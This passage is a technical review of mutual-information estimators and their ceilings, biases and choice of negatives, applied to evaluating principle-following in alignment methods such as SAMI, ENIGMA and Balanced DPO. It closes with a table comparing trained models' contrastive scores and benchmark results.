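With exact averages, both formulas are lower bounds on mutual information for any critic, and the best critic reaches the true value. This guarantee weakens with finite samples because the logarithm of a noisy average tends to be too low, which biases MINE upward, and because a critic scored on its own training data can inflate the estimate by memorising which pairs were real.

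The larger problem is the average of e^T over shuffled pairs. Most pairs give a tiny value, but the few that happen to fit give an enormous one, so those few determine the average. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, point out that such pairs may be too rare to appear in the sample at all. They also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a modest number of samples, and proved a general limit on guaranteed lower bounds.

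Song and Ermon (2019) show in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of NWJ is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. The same bound applies to MINE in large samples. To bring the typical error down to 0.1 nats, a researcher needs at least 900 shuffled pairs when the true value is 2.3 nats, about 15,000 when it is 5, and 2.2 million when it is 10.

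A variable that takes one of ten equally likely principles as its value can share at most 2.3 nats of mutual information with any other variable, so the variance of the estimate is manageable for a short list of principles. The variance becomes severe when both variables can take many values, as when a researcher compares activations with the full text of replies.

Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, limits how large or small e^T can be in the second average. In their tests, this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ, at similar bias, though SMILE is no longer a true lower bound. InfoNCE, the contrastive bound that SAMI builds on, also has low variance, but its estimates cannot exceed a ceiling.

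### Differences of entropies

McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating the two entropies in I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) separately. The researcher trains one model to predict replies without seeing the principle and another to predict them with it. A predictor's expected cross-entropy, its average surprise on new text, is never lower than the true entropy, so both estimates tend to be too high. Their difference can be too high or too low, depending on which predictor is worse, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. But the method can measure large values with realistic amounts of data.

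Language models are well suited to this approach because they already compute the probability of any text. For a prompted measurement with a short list of equally likely principles, the experimenter needs no extra network. After the model writes a reply under one principle, the experimenter computes the probability of that same reply under every principle on the list and takes

log p(y|x,c) − log [average of p(y|x,c′) over all principles c′]

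If a reply has a probability of 0.0006 under "be concise" and 0.0002 under "be thorough", the average is 0.0004, and the reply contributes log 1.5, or 0.41 nats. The average contribution over many replies is an unbiased estimate of the conditional mutual information, provided the model samples its replies from the same probabilities. The same method works for an unprompted measurement if one model is fine-tuned for each principle and each model scores every reply.

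The second premise is therefore relatively easy to satisfy in these cases, but doing so requires the model's probabilities, which outsiders often can't access for commercial models. The method also doesn't apply to activations, because the model doesn't assign them probabilities.

### Checks that do not need the true answer

The true mutual information is usually unknown, so Song and Ermon proposed checking whether an estimate has three properties. When the variables are independent, the estimate should be zero. Processing the data, for example by adding a copy of part of it, should not increase the estimate. The estimate for two independent copies of the same problem should be twice the estimate for one.

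These checks are easy to apply to principles. Shuffling the labels should reduce the estimate to zero. Copying the first paragraph of a reply onto its end should leave the estimate unchanged. If one coin flip determines the length a prompt requests, a second independent flip determines the tone, and the model always complies, the estimate for both instructions together should be 2 bits.

Song and Ermon ran their checks on two collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs). X was an image and Y was its top few rows. For the processing check, they also gave the estimator a second copy of the image and a smaller part of the same rows, which add no information. For the additivity check, they used two unrelated images.

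No estimator passed every check. A method that learned the probability distributions directly did almost perfectly on additivity, but it failed to return zero for independent variables and did poorly on the processing check with photographs. MINE failed the processing check on digits. MINE, SMILE and InfoNCE all failed additivity except when Y contained very few rows. With more rows, their estimates for two images were about the same as for one. Such an estimator could give the same value for a model that follows two principles as for a model that follows one. Song and Ermon conclude that when training to raise such an estimate produces a better model, the improvement may have little to do with mutual information.

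### What current estimators can do

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. Some of its tests used artificial distributions with known mutual information between 0 and 10 nats. Others paired real images so that the true value was known. For example, if both images in a pair always show the same digit and share nothing else, their mutual information is the entropy of the digit, which is at most 2.3 nats.

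The comparison found "no universal winner" among the estimators. The table shows the size of each estimator's error, in nats, on three of the image tests. MINDE-C is a newer estimator that learns the distributions using diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators.

| Estimator | Photographs compressed to 16 numbers, true value 2.3 | Uncompressed digits paired by label, true value 2.3 | Uncompressed digits paired by brightness, true value 5 |
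|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.00 | ran out of time | ran out of time |
| MINE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.30 |
| NWJ | 0.02 | 1.36 | 3.49 |
| MINDE-C | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.93 |

Nearest-neighbour methods took little compute and were hard to outperform on data with few dimensions, but they were impractical on raw images. Critic networks worked with many dimensions if another network had first compressed the images, but they greatly underestimated mutual information when its true value was high. MINDE-C could measure much larger values, but it needed the most data, tended to overestimate when data were scarce, and failed numerically on 512-dimensional embeddings.

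The estimator's accuracy also varied with features of the data unrelated to the dependence between variables. In one 64-dimensional test where the true mutual information was 128 nats, it estimated about 100 nats when the individual variables followed a bell curve and only 50 when they were uniform, although the dependence was identical.

Foresti and colleagues also show that some problems are unstable whatever the estimator. For two jointly Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information I is −½ log(1 − ρ²), and a small error in ρ is multiplied by about e^(2I) in the estimate of I. When I is 5 nats, an error of 0.00001 in ρ shifts the estimate by about 0.2 nats.

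Abdelaleem and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that critic-based estimates are trustworthy when a few hidden variables carry the dependence, however many dimensions the data have. Their procedure builds in several checks:

1. Split the data into one, two, three and up to ten equal subsets, and train a critic on each.
2. Stop training when the estimate on held-out data peaks, and record the estimate on the training data at that point.
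3. Increase the number of dimensions in the critic's internal summary until the estimate stops rising.
4. Plot the estimates against the number of subsets. If the plot is close to a straight line, extend it to infinite data and report the result with an interval. If not, report that estimation failed.

In their main test, two random neural networks turned ten pairs of hidden variables into two lists of 500 numbers with 4 bits of mutual information. With 256 samples, the procedure returned 4.1 ± 0.2 bits. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits. MINDE-C failed on 256 samples and returned 131 bits on 16,384, which is consistent with Foresti and colleagues' finding that it needs a lot of data. Gowri and colleagues' compression method, which had done well in its developers' tests, gave 0.65 bits on 256 samples and 1.6 bits on 16,384.

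These results are impressive, but a wrong estimate can still pass the checks. With 16,384 samples, Abdelaleem and colleagues estimated 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, so more data narrowed the interval but left the true value outside it. In a standard test with a spiral-shaped dependence, the procedure returned 0.69 ± 0.04 nats and passed both of its numerical checks, although the true value was 1.02 nats. A larger critic raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. When Abdelaleem and colleagues applied the procedure to another group's estimator on the 256-sample problem, it returned 1.14 ± 0.15 bits instead of 4, and the formal test for a straight line did not detect the error. They noticed it because the fitted line ran above the data from the smallest subsets, and they added a check for this.

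The low-dimensional condition also matters. With the same 4 bits of mutual information spread over 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimates stayed well below the true value even with about 100,000 samples.

A finite list of principles always meets this condition. With ten principles, everything a reply reveals about which one applied can be summarized in nine numbers, the probabilities of nine of the principles given the reply, because the tenth follows from the rest. Estimating those numbers may still take a lot of data. When Abdelaleem and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch on noisy photographs in ten categories, their estimates were still rising at around 100,000 samples. When they started from a network already trained on photographs, the estimates quickly settled at about 3 bits. Starting from a pretrained language model could presumably help in the same way with replies.

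### Token entropy as "comprehension"

In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a difference of entropies to estimate the mutual information between a query and a response, which they take as a measure of how well a model comprehends the response. Across 20,000 pairs of better and worse responses, they found that models often "comprehend" the two unequally. For harmful queries, the safe response tended to score higher, and they infer that cautious responses are "more easily internalized by the model". Their training method, Balanced DPO, gives less weight to whichever response scores higher.

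The measure is the difference between two entropies, H(y) and H(y|x). Each is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over the L tokens of a response. H(y) uses the probabilities the model gives without the query, and H(y|x) uses those it gives with the query.

Token entropies can yield the entropy of a whole response. By the chain rule of information theory,

H(Y) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂|Y₁) + … + H(Y_L|Y₁, …, Y_{L−1})

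where each term is an average over all the beginnings the model might write. If a researcher samples many responses from the model, adds up the token entropies along each one and averages the totals, the result is an unbiased estimate of H(Y). Zhao and colleagues' calculation differs from this in ways that matter.

Dividing by L turns the total into a per-token average. Suppose the query determines a single yes-or-no choice at the start of a response, and everything after that is predictable. The query then removes 0.69 nats of uncertainty, however long the response is. The average is 0.069 for a ten-token response and 0.0069 for a hundred-token one. Balanced DPO raises these averages to the power 1.5 before computing its weights, so if the short response is preferred, it gets a weight of 0.06 and the long one gets 1.94. Length alone would produce that imbalance. Zhao and colleagues note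 that safe responses may be brief and unsafe ones detailed.

The responses also come from a dataset, whereas the chain rule requires averaging over what the model would write. Zhao and colleagues describe the context for H(y) as text generated by the model. If they mean this literally, H(y) is the same for both responses, and the difference between their mutual information estimates reflects only how uncertain the model is while reading each one after the query.

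The entropy at a position does not depend on which token actually comes next. If a model is 99% sure that a response will begin with "I" and the response begins with "Sure", the entropy is low even though the model is badly wrong. For a single query and response, the quantity that averages to mutual information is log p(y|x) − log p(y), which depends on the actual response. A difference of entropies for a single query can also be negative. Raising a negative number to the power 1.5 does not give a real number, so the weights would be undefined.

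Average token entropy can therefore substitute for whole-response entropy only when the model samples the responses itself and their lengths are similar. This is a bigger problem for the interpretation as comprehension than for the training method. On a test of harmful instructions, Qwen-2-7B responded safely 92% of the time after Balanced DPO and 84% after ordinary DPO. The weights alone raised the figure to only 85%, and most of the gain came from combining them with a factor that rescales the size of each training step. Zhao and colleagues' ablation doesn't include a version with weights based only on response length, which would help to show whether the entropies matter.

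## Why contrastive estimates have a ceiling

SAMI and ENIGMA both use InfoNCE, so the ceiling on InfoNCE estimates applies to both. The ceiling depends on how many alternatives the experimenter compares, so a published figure is hard to interpret without knowing that number.

### A guessing game

InfoNCE estimates mutual information through a guessing game. The experimenter draws a principle at random from a list, and the model writes a reply under it. The experimenter then draws K − 1 more principles, called negatives, from the same list and shuffles them with the true one. A player sees the reply and the K candidates, and says how likely each candidate is to be the true one.

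The player is a scoring function f(c,y), such as a critic network, that rates how well principle c fits reply y. The probability it gives to candidate i is

q(i) = e^f(c_i,y) / Σ e^f(c_j,y)

where the sum runs over all K candidates. The player's loss is −ln q for the true candidate. This is zero for a player who was certain and right, and large for one who was confident about the wrong candidate. A player who ignores the reply gives every candidate a probability of 1/K and loses ln K each time. The estimate is the improvement over that player:

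InfoNCE = ln K − average loss

The loss is never negative because no probability exceeds 1, so the estimate never exceeds ln K. With four candidates, the ceiling is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. The task is only to identify which of K positions holds the true principle, and the answer carries at most ln K nats of information.

The estimate is also a lower bound on mutual information. If J is the position of the true principle, then on average

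InfoNCE ≤ I(J;Y | c₁, …, c_K) ≤ I(C;Y)

The first inequality holds because no player can do better on average than one who knows the correct probabilities. The second holds because the reply depends on the candidates and the position only through the principle they determine, so it can't contain more information about the position than about that principle.

The original derivation of the bound relied on an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first full proof. For the bound to hold, the negatives must come from the same distribution as the true principle. If the experimenter can choose them freely, the estimate can exceed the true mutual information, as a counterexample in *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) shows.

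Poole and colleagues also identify the best possible critic, which scores each candidate by ln p(y|c), the log-probability of the reply under that principle. A language model can compute this itself, so SAMI doesn't need to train a separate critic.

### 64 principles and four candidates

Suppose a developer has a list of 64 equally likely principles, so a reply can reveal at most 6 bits about which one applied. Three models differ in how much their replies reveal:

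- The first writes recognisably different replies under every principle, which gives 6 bits.
- The second treats the list as eight groups of eight. It might respond to "be concise", "be brief" and "avoid padding" in exactly the same way. Its replies reveal the group and nothing more, which gives 3 bits.
- The third distinguishes only between two halves of the list, which gives 1 bit.

The experimenter uses the best possible player and draws three negatives at random with replacement, so the same principle can come up twice.

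With the first model, the player finds the true principle unless a negative happens to repeat it, which occurs in about 5% of games. The estimate is 1.95 bits. With the second model, the player can't tell the true principle from a negative in the same group. The player scores the full 2 bits in the 67% of games where no negative is in that group, and 1 bit in the 29% where one negative is. The remaining games score little or nothing, and the average is 1.64 bits.

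The table shows how the estimates, in bits, change as the experimenter adds candidates.

| Candidates | Ceiling | All 64 distinct (true value 6) | Eight groups (true value 3) | Two halves (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.95 | 1.64 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.78 | 2.63 | 0.95 |
| 64 | 6 | 5.18 | 2.92 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 5.96 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

With four candidates, the first model's replies reveal twice as much as the second's, but its estimate is only 19% higher. The ranking is still correct and would be easy to detect, because 250 games per model reduce the random error to about 0.03 bits. But the second model confuses each principle on the list with seven others, and a reader who saw only its estimate of 1.64 bits, with a ceiling of 2, might well conclude that it distinguishes most of them.

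An estimate can be wrong even when it is far below the ceiling. The third model's true value is well below the ceiling, and its estimate is still about a fifth too low.

### Bias in exchange for variance

NWJ has no ceiling, but its variance grows exponentially with the true mutual information. Poole and colleagues show that NWJ is closely related to InfoNCE. Both divide the score of the true pair by an estimate of the average score. In NWJ, a few rare pairs can dominate that average. InfoNCE includes the true pair in the average, so the ratio can never exceed K, however high the true pair scores. This limit on the ratio keeps the variance low but also creates the ceiling.

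In tests on correlated Gaussian variables with 20 dimensions, where the true mutual information and the optimal critic are known, NWJ was right on average but very noisy when mutual information was high and the sample was small. InfoNCE was stable, but once it reached its ceiling, its error grew by one nat for every nat added to the true value.

Poole and colleagues then built a family of estimators between the two. A setting α controls how much the average relies on the candidates in the game rather than on a separate learned estimate of how common the reply is. The ceiling becomes ln(K/α). With four candidates and α = 0.01, it is about 6 nats, which would be more than enough for 64 principles, but the variance rises as α falls. None of the estimators they tried had both low bias and low variance when mutual information was high and the sample was small.

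A poor measure of mutual information can still be a good training objective. In a simple test where the correct direction for each training step was known, InfoNCE-like objectives gave the most accurate steps when mutual information and the sample were both small. SAMI is roughly in this situation because it trains on two constitutions at a time.

The ceiling does influence when such training stops having an effect. The push on the true candidate's score is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the player already gives it. With two constitutions, q is 0.5 for a player guessing at random. Once each answer is 99 times as likely under its own constitution as under the other, q is 0.99, and the push to make the answers more distinct is a fiftieth of its original size.

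### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

Other methods avoid the ln K ceiling, but McAllester and Stratos proved that any method with a sufficiently strong guarantee has a ceiling of its own. Their theorem concerns methods that take N sampled pairs and return a number B. The guarantee is that B is no greater than the true mutual information with a probability of at least 99%, whatever distribution the pairs came from. Statisticians call such a bound distribution-free and high-confidence. For any such method and at least 50 samples, with a probability of at least 96%,

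B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats

This holds however large the true mutual information is.

The proof relies on events too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose an experimenter collects 250 replies and no two are alike. The model might have trillions of possible replies, or it might choose at random from only four million, because 250 draws from four million equally likely replies have less than a 1% chance of including a repeat. If there are only four million, the entropy of the replies is ln 4,000,000, or 15.2 nats, and their mutual information with anything else can't be higher. The sample looks the same either way, so a method that reported 50 nats as a guaranteed lower bound would be wrong if the model had only four million replies.

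The general proof applies the same argument to any distribution. McAllester and Stratos keep the most common outcomes and replace all the rarer ones with equally likely outcomes. The number of these is a fixed multiple of N², large enough that a sample of N will probably contain no repeats among them. The original distribution and its replacement then produce the same pattern of repeats, so a cautious estimate can't exceed the replacement's entropy, which is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant.

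For 250 samples, the limit is 16 nats, or 23 bits. This limit doesn't affect an experiment with four constitutions, where the true value is at most 1.39 nats. A list of equally likely principles would need about nine million entries for its entropy to reach the limit.

The limit does matter for activations and free text. McAllester and Stratos estimated the mutual information between pairs of related news articles at 120 bits, and between English sentences and their German translations at 55 bits. Certifying 120 bits without assumptions about the distribution would take about 10¹⁷ pairs. A contrastive estimate would need at least 2¹²⁰ candidates for its ceiling to reach 120 bits.

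### Three ways around the ceiling

The most direct remedy is to use more negatives. *Simpler, Faster, Stronger* (2021), which calls the problem the "log-K curse", states that InfoNCE converges to the true mutual information as K grows without limit. The table above shows this convergence, which is slow when the true value is high. The number of candidates has to be well above e^I, where I is the true value in nats, and the experimenter has to score each reply under every candidate. This is feasible for a list of 64 principles but impossible for news articles.

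Adding negatives also doesn't help if the estimate is low for another reason. In one of McAllester and Stratos's tests, 128 candidates put the ceiling at 4.85 nats, above the true value of 4.13. The contrastive estimate was still only 2.73, even though they had tuned the estimator's settings to get as close to the true value as possible.

ENIGMA's training diagnostics are similarly far from their ceiling. Seneque and colleagues compared the true principle with two others, so their estimate could not exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Their two main models scored 0.094 and 0.102. A model trained only to produce the right format scored −0.019, although true mutual information is never negative. The researchers explain that a small number of negative examples and poorly calibrated scores can bias the estimate, and advise readers to compare the figures between runs instead of treating them as absolute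 amounts.

Another option is to use an estimator that isn't guaranteed to be a bound. McAllester and Stratos's difference-of-entropies method is not a bound in either direction, so their theorem doesn't apply to it. On a problem with a true value of 106.3 nats, it returned 104.2, while the contrastive estimate stayed at 4.85. But when they shuffled the articles and the translations so that the true values were zero, the method returned −2.4 and −2.6 bits. Errors of that size hardly matter next to 120 bits, but they are larger than the most a reply could reveal about a choice between four constitutions.

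For a short list of principles, the best option is to use exact likelihoods and include the whole list among the candidates. InfoNCE normally underestimates mutual information because a few random candidates give a poor estimate of the reply's overall probability. With four equally likely constitutions, each included exactly once, that probability is the average of the reply's probabilities under the four. InfoNCE then becomes the likelihood calculation described earlier for short lists, which estimates the conditional mutual information without bias. The ceiling is still ln 4, but it no longer distorts the estimate because ln 4 is the entropy of the list, which the true value can't exceed.

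When a list is too long for this, the experimenter can use a method from Poole and colleagues to measure the gap between the lower bound and an upper bound, which is computed the same way but leaves the true principle out of the average. With too few candidates, the upper bound is nearly useless. For the model that separates all 64 principles, it is infinite, because in most games none of the other candidates could have produced the reply.

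The exact result does not apply to the second half of SAMI's formula. The first half measures how well a player can identify which constitution produced a given response, the second half measures how well the player can identify which response came from a given constitution, and the formula averages the two. Log-probability is a poor score for the second task because a long response is much less probable than a short one under any constitution. Suppose the instruction is "be thorough", and the model gives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ to the detailed answer it wrote and 10⁻³ to a short refusal it wrote under another instruction. The player will confidently pick the refusal. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response reduces this problem, but the scores are then no longer exact likelihoods. The ln K ceiling applies to both halves whatever the scores are.

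### SAMI's starting values

In the dialogue experiment that introduced SAMI, Fränken and colleagues report that before any training, the lower bound on conditional mutual information was 1.27 for ordinary requests and 1.91 for harmful ones. They don't give a unit or state how many candidates they used to compute these figures.

Training used two constitutions per query. With two candidates, the estimate can be at most 0.69 nats (1 bit). Both values exceed that limit in either unit, so the evaluation can't have used the same calculation. The paper describes the figures as measuring dependence on its list of dialogue constitutions, which has four entries. If all four were candidates, the limit would be 1.39 nats (2 bits), and the value for harmful requests would be too high to be in nats, whatever the scoring function.

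If the figures are in bits, the untrained model already scored 96% of the maximum on harmful requests. Assuming its errors were spread evenly, an observer could have named the constitution from the response about 99% of the time. SAMI could have raised the score by at most 0.09 bits. Yet GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's in 77% of comparisons on these requests, so it must have been judging mostly something other than how clearly the response identified its constitution. A base model with no assistant training would also have a nearly perfect score, which would make a high score very weak evidence of an internalized value.

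The researchers could also have pooled constitutions or responses from several queries to get seven or more candidates, which would allow 1.91 nats. Or they could have added the two halves of the formula instead of averaging them, which would double the ceiling. In either case, the untrained model would have had more room to improve.

The short program printed in the paper doesn't establish the unit of the reported figures or the number of candidates. It computes only the training loss, using natural logarithms, so an estimate taken directly from it would be in nats. Fränken and colleagues also released their full code, which is the obvious place to look for both. They present the figures as a sanity check and base their main claims on GPT-4's comparisons, which this uncertainty doesn't affect.

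The estimates in the summarisation experiment, which used principles written by a small model, started much lower, at 0.10 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for the larger Mixtral 8x7B. Both are far below the ceiling in either unit. After training, Mistral 7B won 71% of comparisons with its original version, which is between its results for ordinary and harmful requests in the dialogue experiment. Its starting estimate was less than a tenth of that in the dialogue experiment, but the judged quality of its answers improved about as much.

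### Replies without randomness

Even if we knew the unit and the number of candidates, the SAMI figures would have another problem. Fränken and colleagues generated all their responses at temperature 0, a setting that makes a language model always pick the most probable token. At temperature 1, the model would instead pick each token at random according to its own probabilities.

At that setting, a given query and constitution always produce the same response. If the four constitutions produce four different responses, anyone who knows which constitution produces which response can identify the constitution with certainty, and the true mutual information is the full 2 bits. This is true even if the responses are four refusals that differ by a single comma.

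The formula scores the responses with the model's ordinary probabilities, so the reported figures aren't automatically at the maximum. But the responses and the probabilities then come from two different settings, so the result is not the mutual information of either setting.

For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request with 51% probability under the harmless constitution and 49% under the harmful one.

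| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| True mutual information at temperature 1 | 0.0003 bits |
| Temperature-0 responses scored with ordinary probabilities | 0.03 bits |
| True mutual information at temperature 0 | 1 bit |

At temperature 1, this model refuses 51% of the time under one constitution and complies 51% of the time under the other, so the constitution makes almost no difference. At temperature 0, the model always picks the more probable response, so it always refuses under the first constitution and always complies under the second. The mixed calculation gives about 100 times the mutual information at temperature 1 and about 1/35 of the mutual information at temperature 0.

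The mixed figure is still a valid lower bound on mutual information at temperature 0, as long as the game includes every constitution. But that mutual information is at its maximum whenever the responses differ, so the bound adds no information. The figure measures how strongly the model's own probabilities favour the correct constitution for its most probable response. This is reasonable to track during training, but it doesn't estimate how much a typical response, sampled with some randomness, would reveal. To estimate that, an experimenter would sample the responses at temperature 1, score each under all four constitutions, and report the result in stated units next to the entropy of the list.

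## How the choice of negatives changes the result

A contrastive estimate depends on which wrong candidates, or negatives, the experimenter includes, as well as how many. The third premise, that the comparison set makes the estimate specific to the principle, depends on this choice. With different negatives, the same replies from the same model can score anywhere from zero to the ceiling.

### A fair game

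The InfoNCE bound requires negatives to come from the same distribution as the true principle. When they do, a player who hasn't seen the reply has no reason to prefer one candidate to another.

Suppose an experimenter puts "be concise" in half of the prompts and "keep it short" in the other half, and the model answers identically under both. The mutual information between instruction and reply is zero. But in the game, the experimenter uses "write in French" and "write in verse" as the two negatives. Every reply is short English prose, which is far more probable under the true instruction than under either negative. The player can therefore identify the true instruction almost with certainty, and the score approaches ln 3, or 1.10 nats, the maximum for three candidates.

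A player could do equally well without reading any replies, because "write in French" and "write in verse" are never the right answer.

The score would be correct for a different experiment. If the prompts had contained "be concise", "write in French" and "write in verse" equally often, the replies really would have revealed 1.10 nats about the instruction. More generally, with exact likelihoods and a large number of negatives, the score approaches

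I(C;Y) + D(p‖q)

where p is the distribution of replies under the principles being tested and q is their distribution under the negatives. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln[p(y)/q(y)] over replies drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. In the example, I is zero and D supplies the whole score.

The examples in a batch must also be independent of each other. In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested pairs of numbers with one part drawn afresh for each pair and another shared by the whole batch. The InfoNCE score exceeded the true mutual information. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* gives settings for a version of this test under which the true mutual information is 0.02 nats. It rises to 0.83 nats when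 the shared part is held fixed, as it is within a batch.

When all the candidates in a game concern the same query, the game estimates mutual information conditional on that query, which can be larger than unconditional mutual information. An experimenter may want either quantity, but readers need to know which one was estimated.

### Negatives that are too close

The opposite error is to choose negatives so similar to the true principle that they hide a real effect. Suppose a list contains three ways of asking for a short answer and three ways of asking for a long one. The model always obeys but treats the three versions of each request identically, so its replies carry exactly 1 bit of information about the instruction. The experimenter draws two negatives, with replacement, and uses the best possible player.

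| Where the negatives come from | Average score (true value 1 bit) |
|---|---|
| Only requests for the opposite length | 1.58 bits |
| The whole list, at random | 0.69 bits |
| Only requests for the same length | 0 bits |

Only the middle row meets the sampling condition. The estimate in the last row is below the true value, so it is a valid lower bound, but a reader might conclude from it that the model ignores instructions about length.

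### Hard negatives and false negatives

A hard negative is a wrong candidate that closely resembles the right one. A false negative is a right candidate that is treated as wrong. Most research on both is about training systems to recognise images or find documents, where the aim is a useful model rather than an accurate estimate of mutual information.

*Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* proves that the estimate is still a lower bound on mutual information with some kinds of hard negatives, roughly those that all fit better than an average candidate. However, the bound becomes looser. In a test with a true value of 0.020, random negatives gave an estimate of 0.013. As the negatives became harder, the estimate on the same data fell to 0.002 and eventually to 0.000002.

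Training with hard negatives improved image classification by about two to five percentage points in most comparisons. It worked better when the researchers left out the closest matches, which might show the same thing as the original image, and introduced hard negatives gradually.

False negatives are common when the program picks candidates at random. If images fall into ten equally common classes, one random negative in ten belongs to the same class as the true match. *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (Chuang, Robinson and colleagues, 2020) reduced the problem by estimating how much such negatives contribute to the loss and subtracting that amount. This raised accuracy on one image dataset by 4.3 percentage points. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (2020) got its best results on the same dataset by combining this kind of correction with hard negatives.

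Looking for hard negatives can make false negatives much more common. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o to check search-engine training data in which the negatives were passages resembling the right answer. More than half of the examples from one large web-search collection contained at least one negative that answered the question, compared with about 3% in a collection of scientific papers. Relabelling these passages as correct improved search results more than deleting them did. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, found that relabelling the clear cases and deleting the ambiguous ones works best.

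These repairs suit training, but some of them would distort a measurement. The earlier model treats 64 principles as eight groups of eight, so its replies reveal 3 bits. With 16 candidates drawn at random, the score was 2.63 bits. Because the model answers identically under every principle in a group, an experimenter might treat negatives from the true principle's group as false negatives and remove them. The player would then win every game and the score would be 4 bits, more than the replies contain. Same-group negatives that are drawn at random belong in the estimate because the model fails to distinguish them from the true principle.

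Another fix is to keep the negatives but weight them. *Rethinking Negative Pairs in Code Search* (2023) applies this idea, known as importance sampling, to cases where negatives are drawn uniformly but the distribution of interest isn't uniform. If "be concise" appears in half of the prompts but makes up a tenth of the negatives, each appearance among the negatives should count five times. Weighting can't fix the French example, because the two instructions in use never appear among the negatives.

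### ENIGMA's training loop

ENIGMA illustrates most of these problems, partly because its developers, Seneque and colleagues at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), published enough detail to check. They used nine principles from the ABC's editorial policies, such as presenting a diversity of perspectives. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on 20,000 questions from a public dataset that also contains worked reference answers.

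1. The program puts one ABC principle in the prompt with a question, and the model writes four replies.
2. Each reply earns a reward of 1 if it has exactly the required format, with marked sections for reasoning and answer. The program doesn't check whether the answer is correct.
3. A reply can earn a small extra reward if it is more probable under its own principle than under two "shadow" principles. The program aims to keep this at about a fifth of the total reward.
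4. The program adjusts the parameters to favour replies that did better than the other replies to the same prompt. The same adjustment also raises a contrastive score modelled on SAMI's and limits how far the model's activations drift from the original model's.

The contrastive score in the last step may not isolate the principle. SAMI compares constitutions on the same query. In ENIGMA's appendix, the candidates are whole prompts from the same batch, which can differ in both question and principle. An answer about photosynthesis is easy to match to the question about photosynthesis, so the model could score well while ignoring the principles. (The main text defines the score with the question held fixed, which would avoid the problem.)

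Seneque and colleagues base their claim of "lower-bound evidence" for principle encoding on an index they computed before training and a contrastive score they recorded during training.

### An index that depends on the opposing principles

The Sufficiency Index is meant to predict which principles will work well in training. It compares the ABC principles with a set of opposing principles written by a language model, using 1,000 questions and their reference answers. It has three components:

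- how much an ABC principle in the prompt raises the probability of the reference answer (weight 0.6)
- how strongly the answers are associated with the ABC principles, minus the same figure for the opposing principles (weight 0.3)
- how often an ABC principle raises the answer's probability more than an opposing principle does (weight 0.1)

The first set of opposing principles, mostly simple reversals such as "Yield editorial control to outside interests," gave a low index. The researchers then asked for opposing principles that shared fewer words with the originals and described concrete procedures, such as publishing claims without contacting primary sources. The ABC principles stayed the same. These are the results for the 1B model.

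| Measurement | First opposing set | Rewritten opposing set |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in answer probability from ABC principles | 0.123 bits per token | 0.123 bits per token |
| Contrastive score, ABC principles | 1.40 bits | 1.40 bits |
| Contrastive score, opposing principles | 0.62 bits | 0.00 bits |
| Difference in association | 2.42 | 6.44 |
| Pairings in which the ABC principle helped more | 7% | 27% |
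| Sufficiency Index | 0.715 | 1.959 |

The index nearly tripled even though the model, the ABC principles and the answers stayed the same. Seneque and colleagues describe standardising the components before weighting them, but the published totals match a weighted sum of the raw figures, with the last component rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the totals were calculated this way, the difference in association accounts for about 1.21 of the 1.24-point rise, and the component with the largest weight contributes only 0.07 to either total. The index rose in the same way for the 4B version of Gemma 3, from 0.582 to 1.956.

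A developer could therefore raise the index by choosing opposing principles that have less to do with the answers, such as instructions to write French verse.

Another problem is that, with the first opposing set, telling the model to mislead the audience, for example, usually made the reference answer more probable than the corresponding kind of ABC principle did. After the rewrite, this was still true in 73% of pairings. Seneque and colleagues acknowledge that many of the opposing principles are "leaky" in this sense, and suggest that even a bad instruction can make a correct answer more likely.

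The 1.40 bits can't be a lower bound on how much information the answers carry about the principles. The answers were in the dataset before anyone added a principle to the prompt, so the reference answer to a given question is the same whichever principle accompanies it, and the conditional mutual information is zero. If the true principle and the alternatives were drawn the same way and paired with the same question, no scoring function could average more than zero. One possible explanation for the positive figure is that the candidates also differed in their questions, as in the training score. In any case, the figure describes how the model assigns probabilities to text it didn't write, and doesn't measure whether its own replies follow the principles.

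### Nearly equal scores and opposite results

The score recorded during training is more relevant because it uses the model's own replies. It also holds the question fixed and draws its two negatives from the ABC list. Seneque and colleagues trained one model with each version of the principle set and compared the models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

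| Model | Contrastive score (ceiling 1.10 nats) | TruthfulQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | not reported | 38.1% | 13.6% |
| Trained on format only | −0.019 | 36.1% | 14.1% |
| Trained on format plus random noise | 0.008 | 33.9% | 18.3% |
| ENIGMA, high index | 0.094 | 50.2% | 20.5% |
| ENIGMA, low index | 0.102 | 24.0% | 23.7% |

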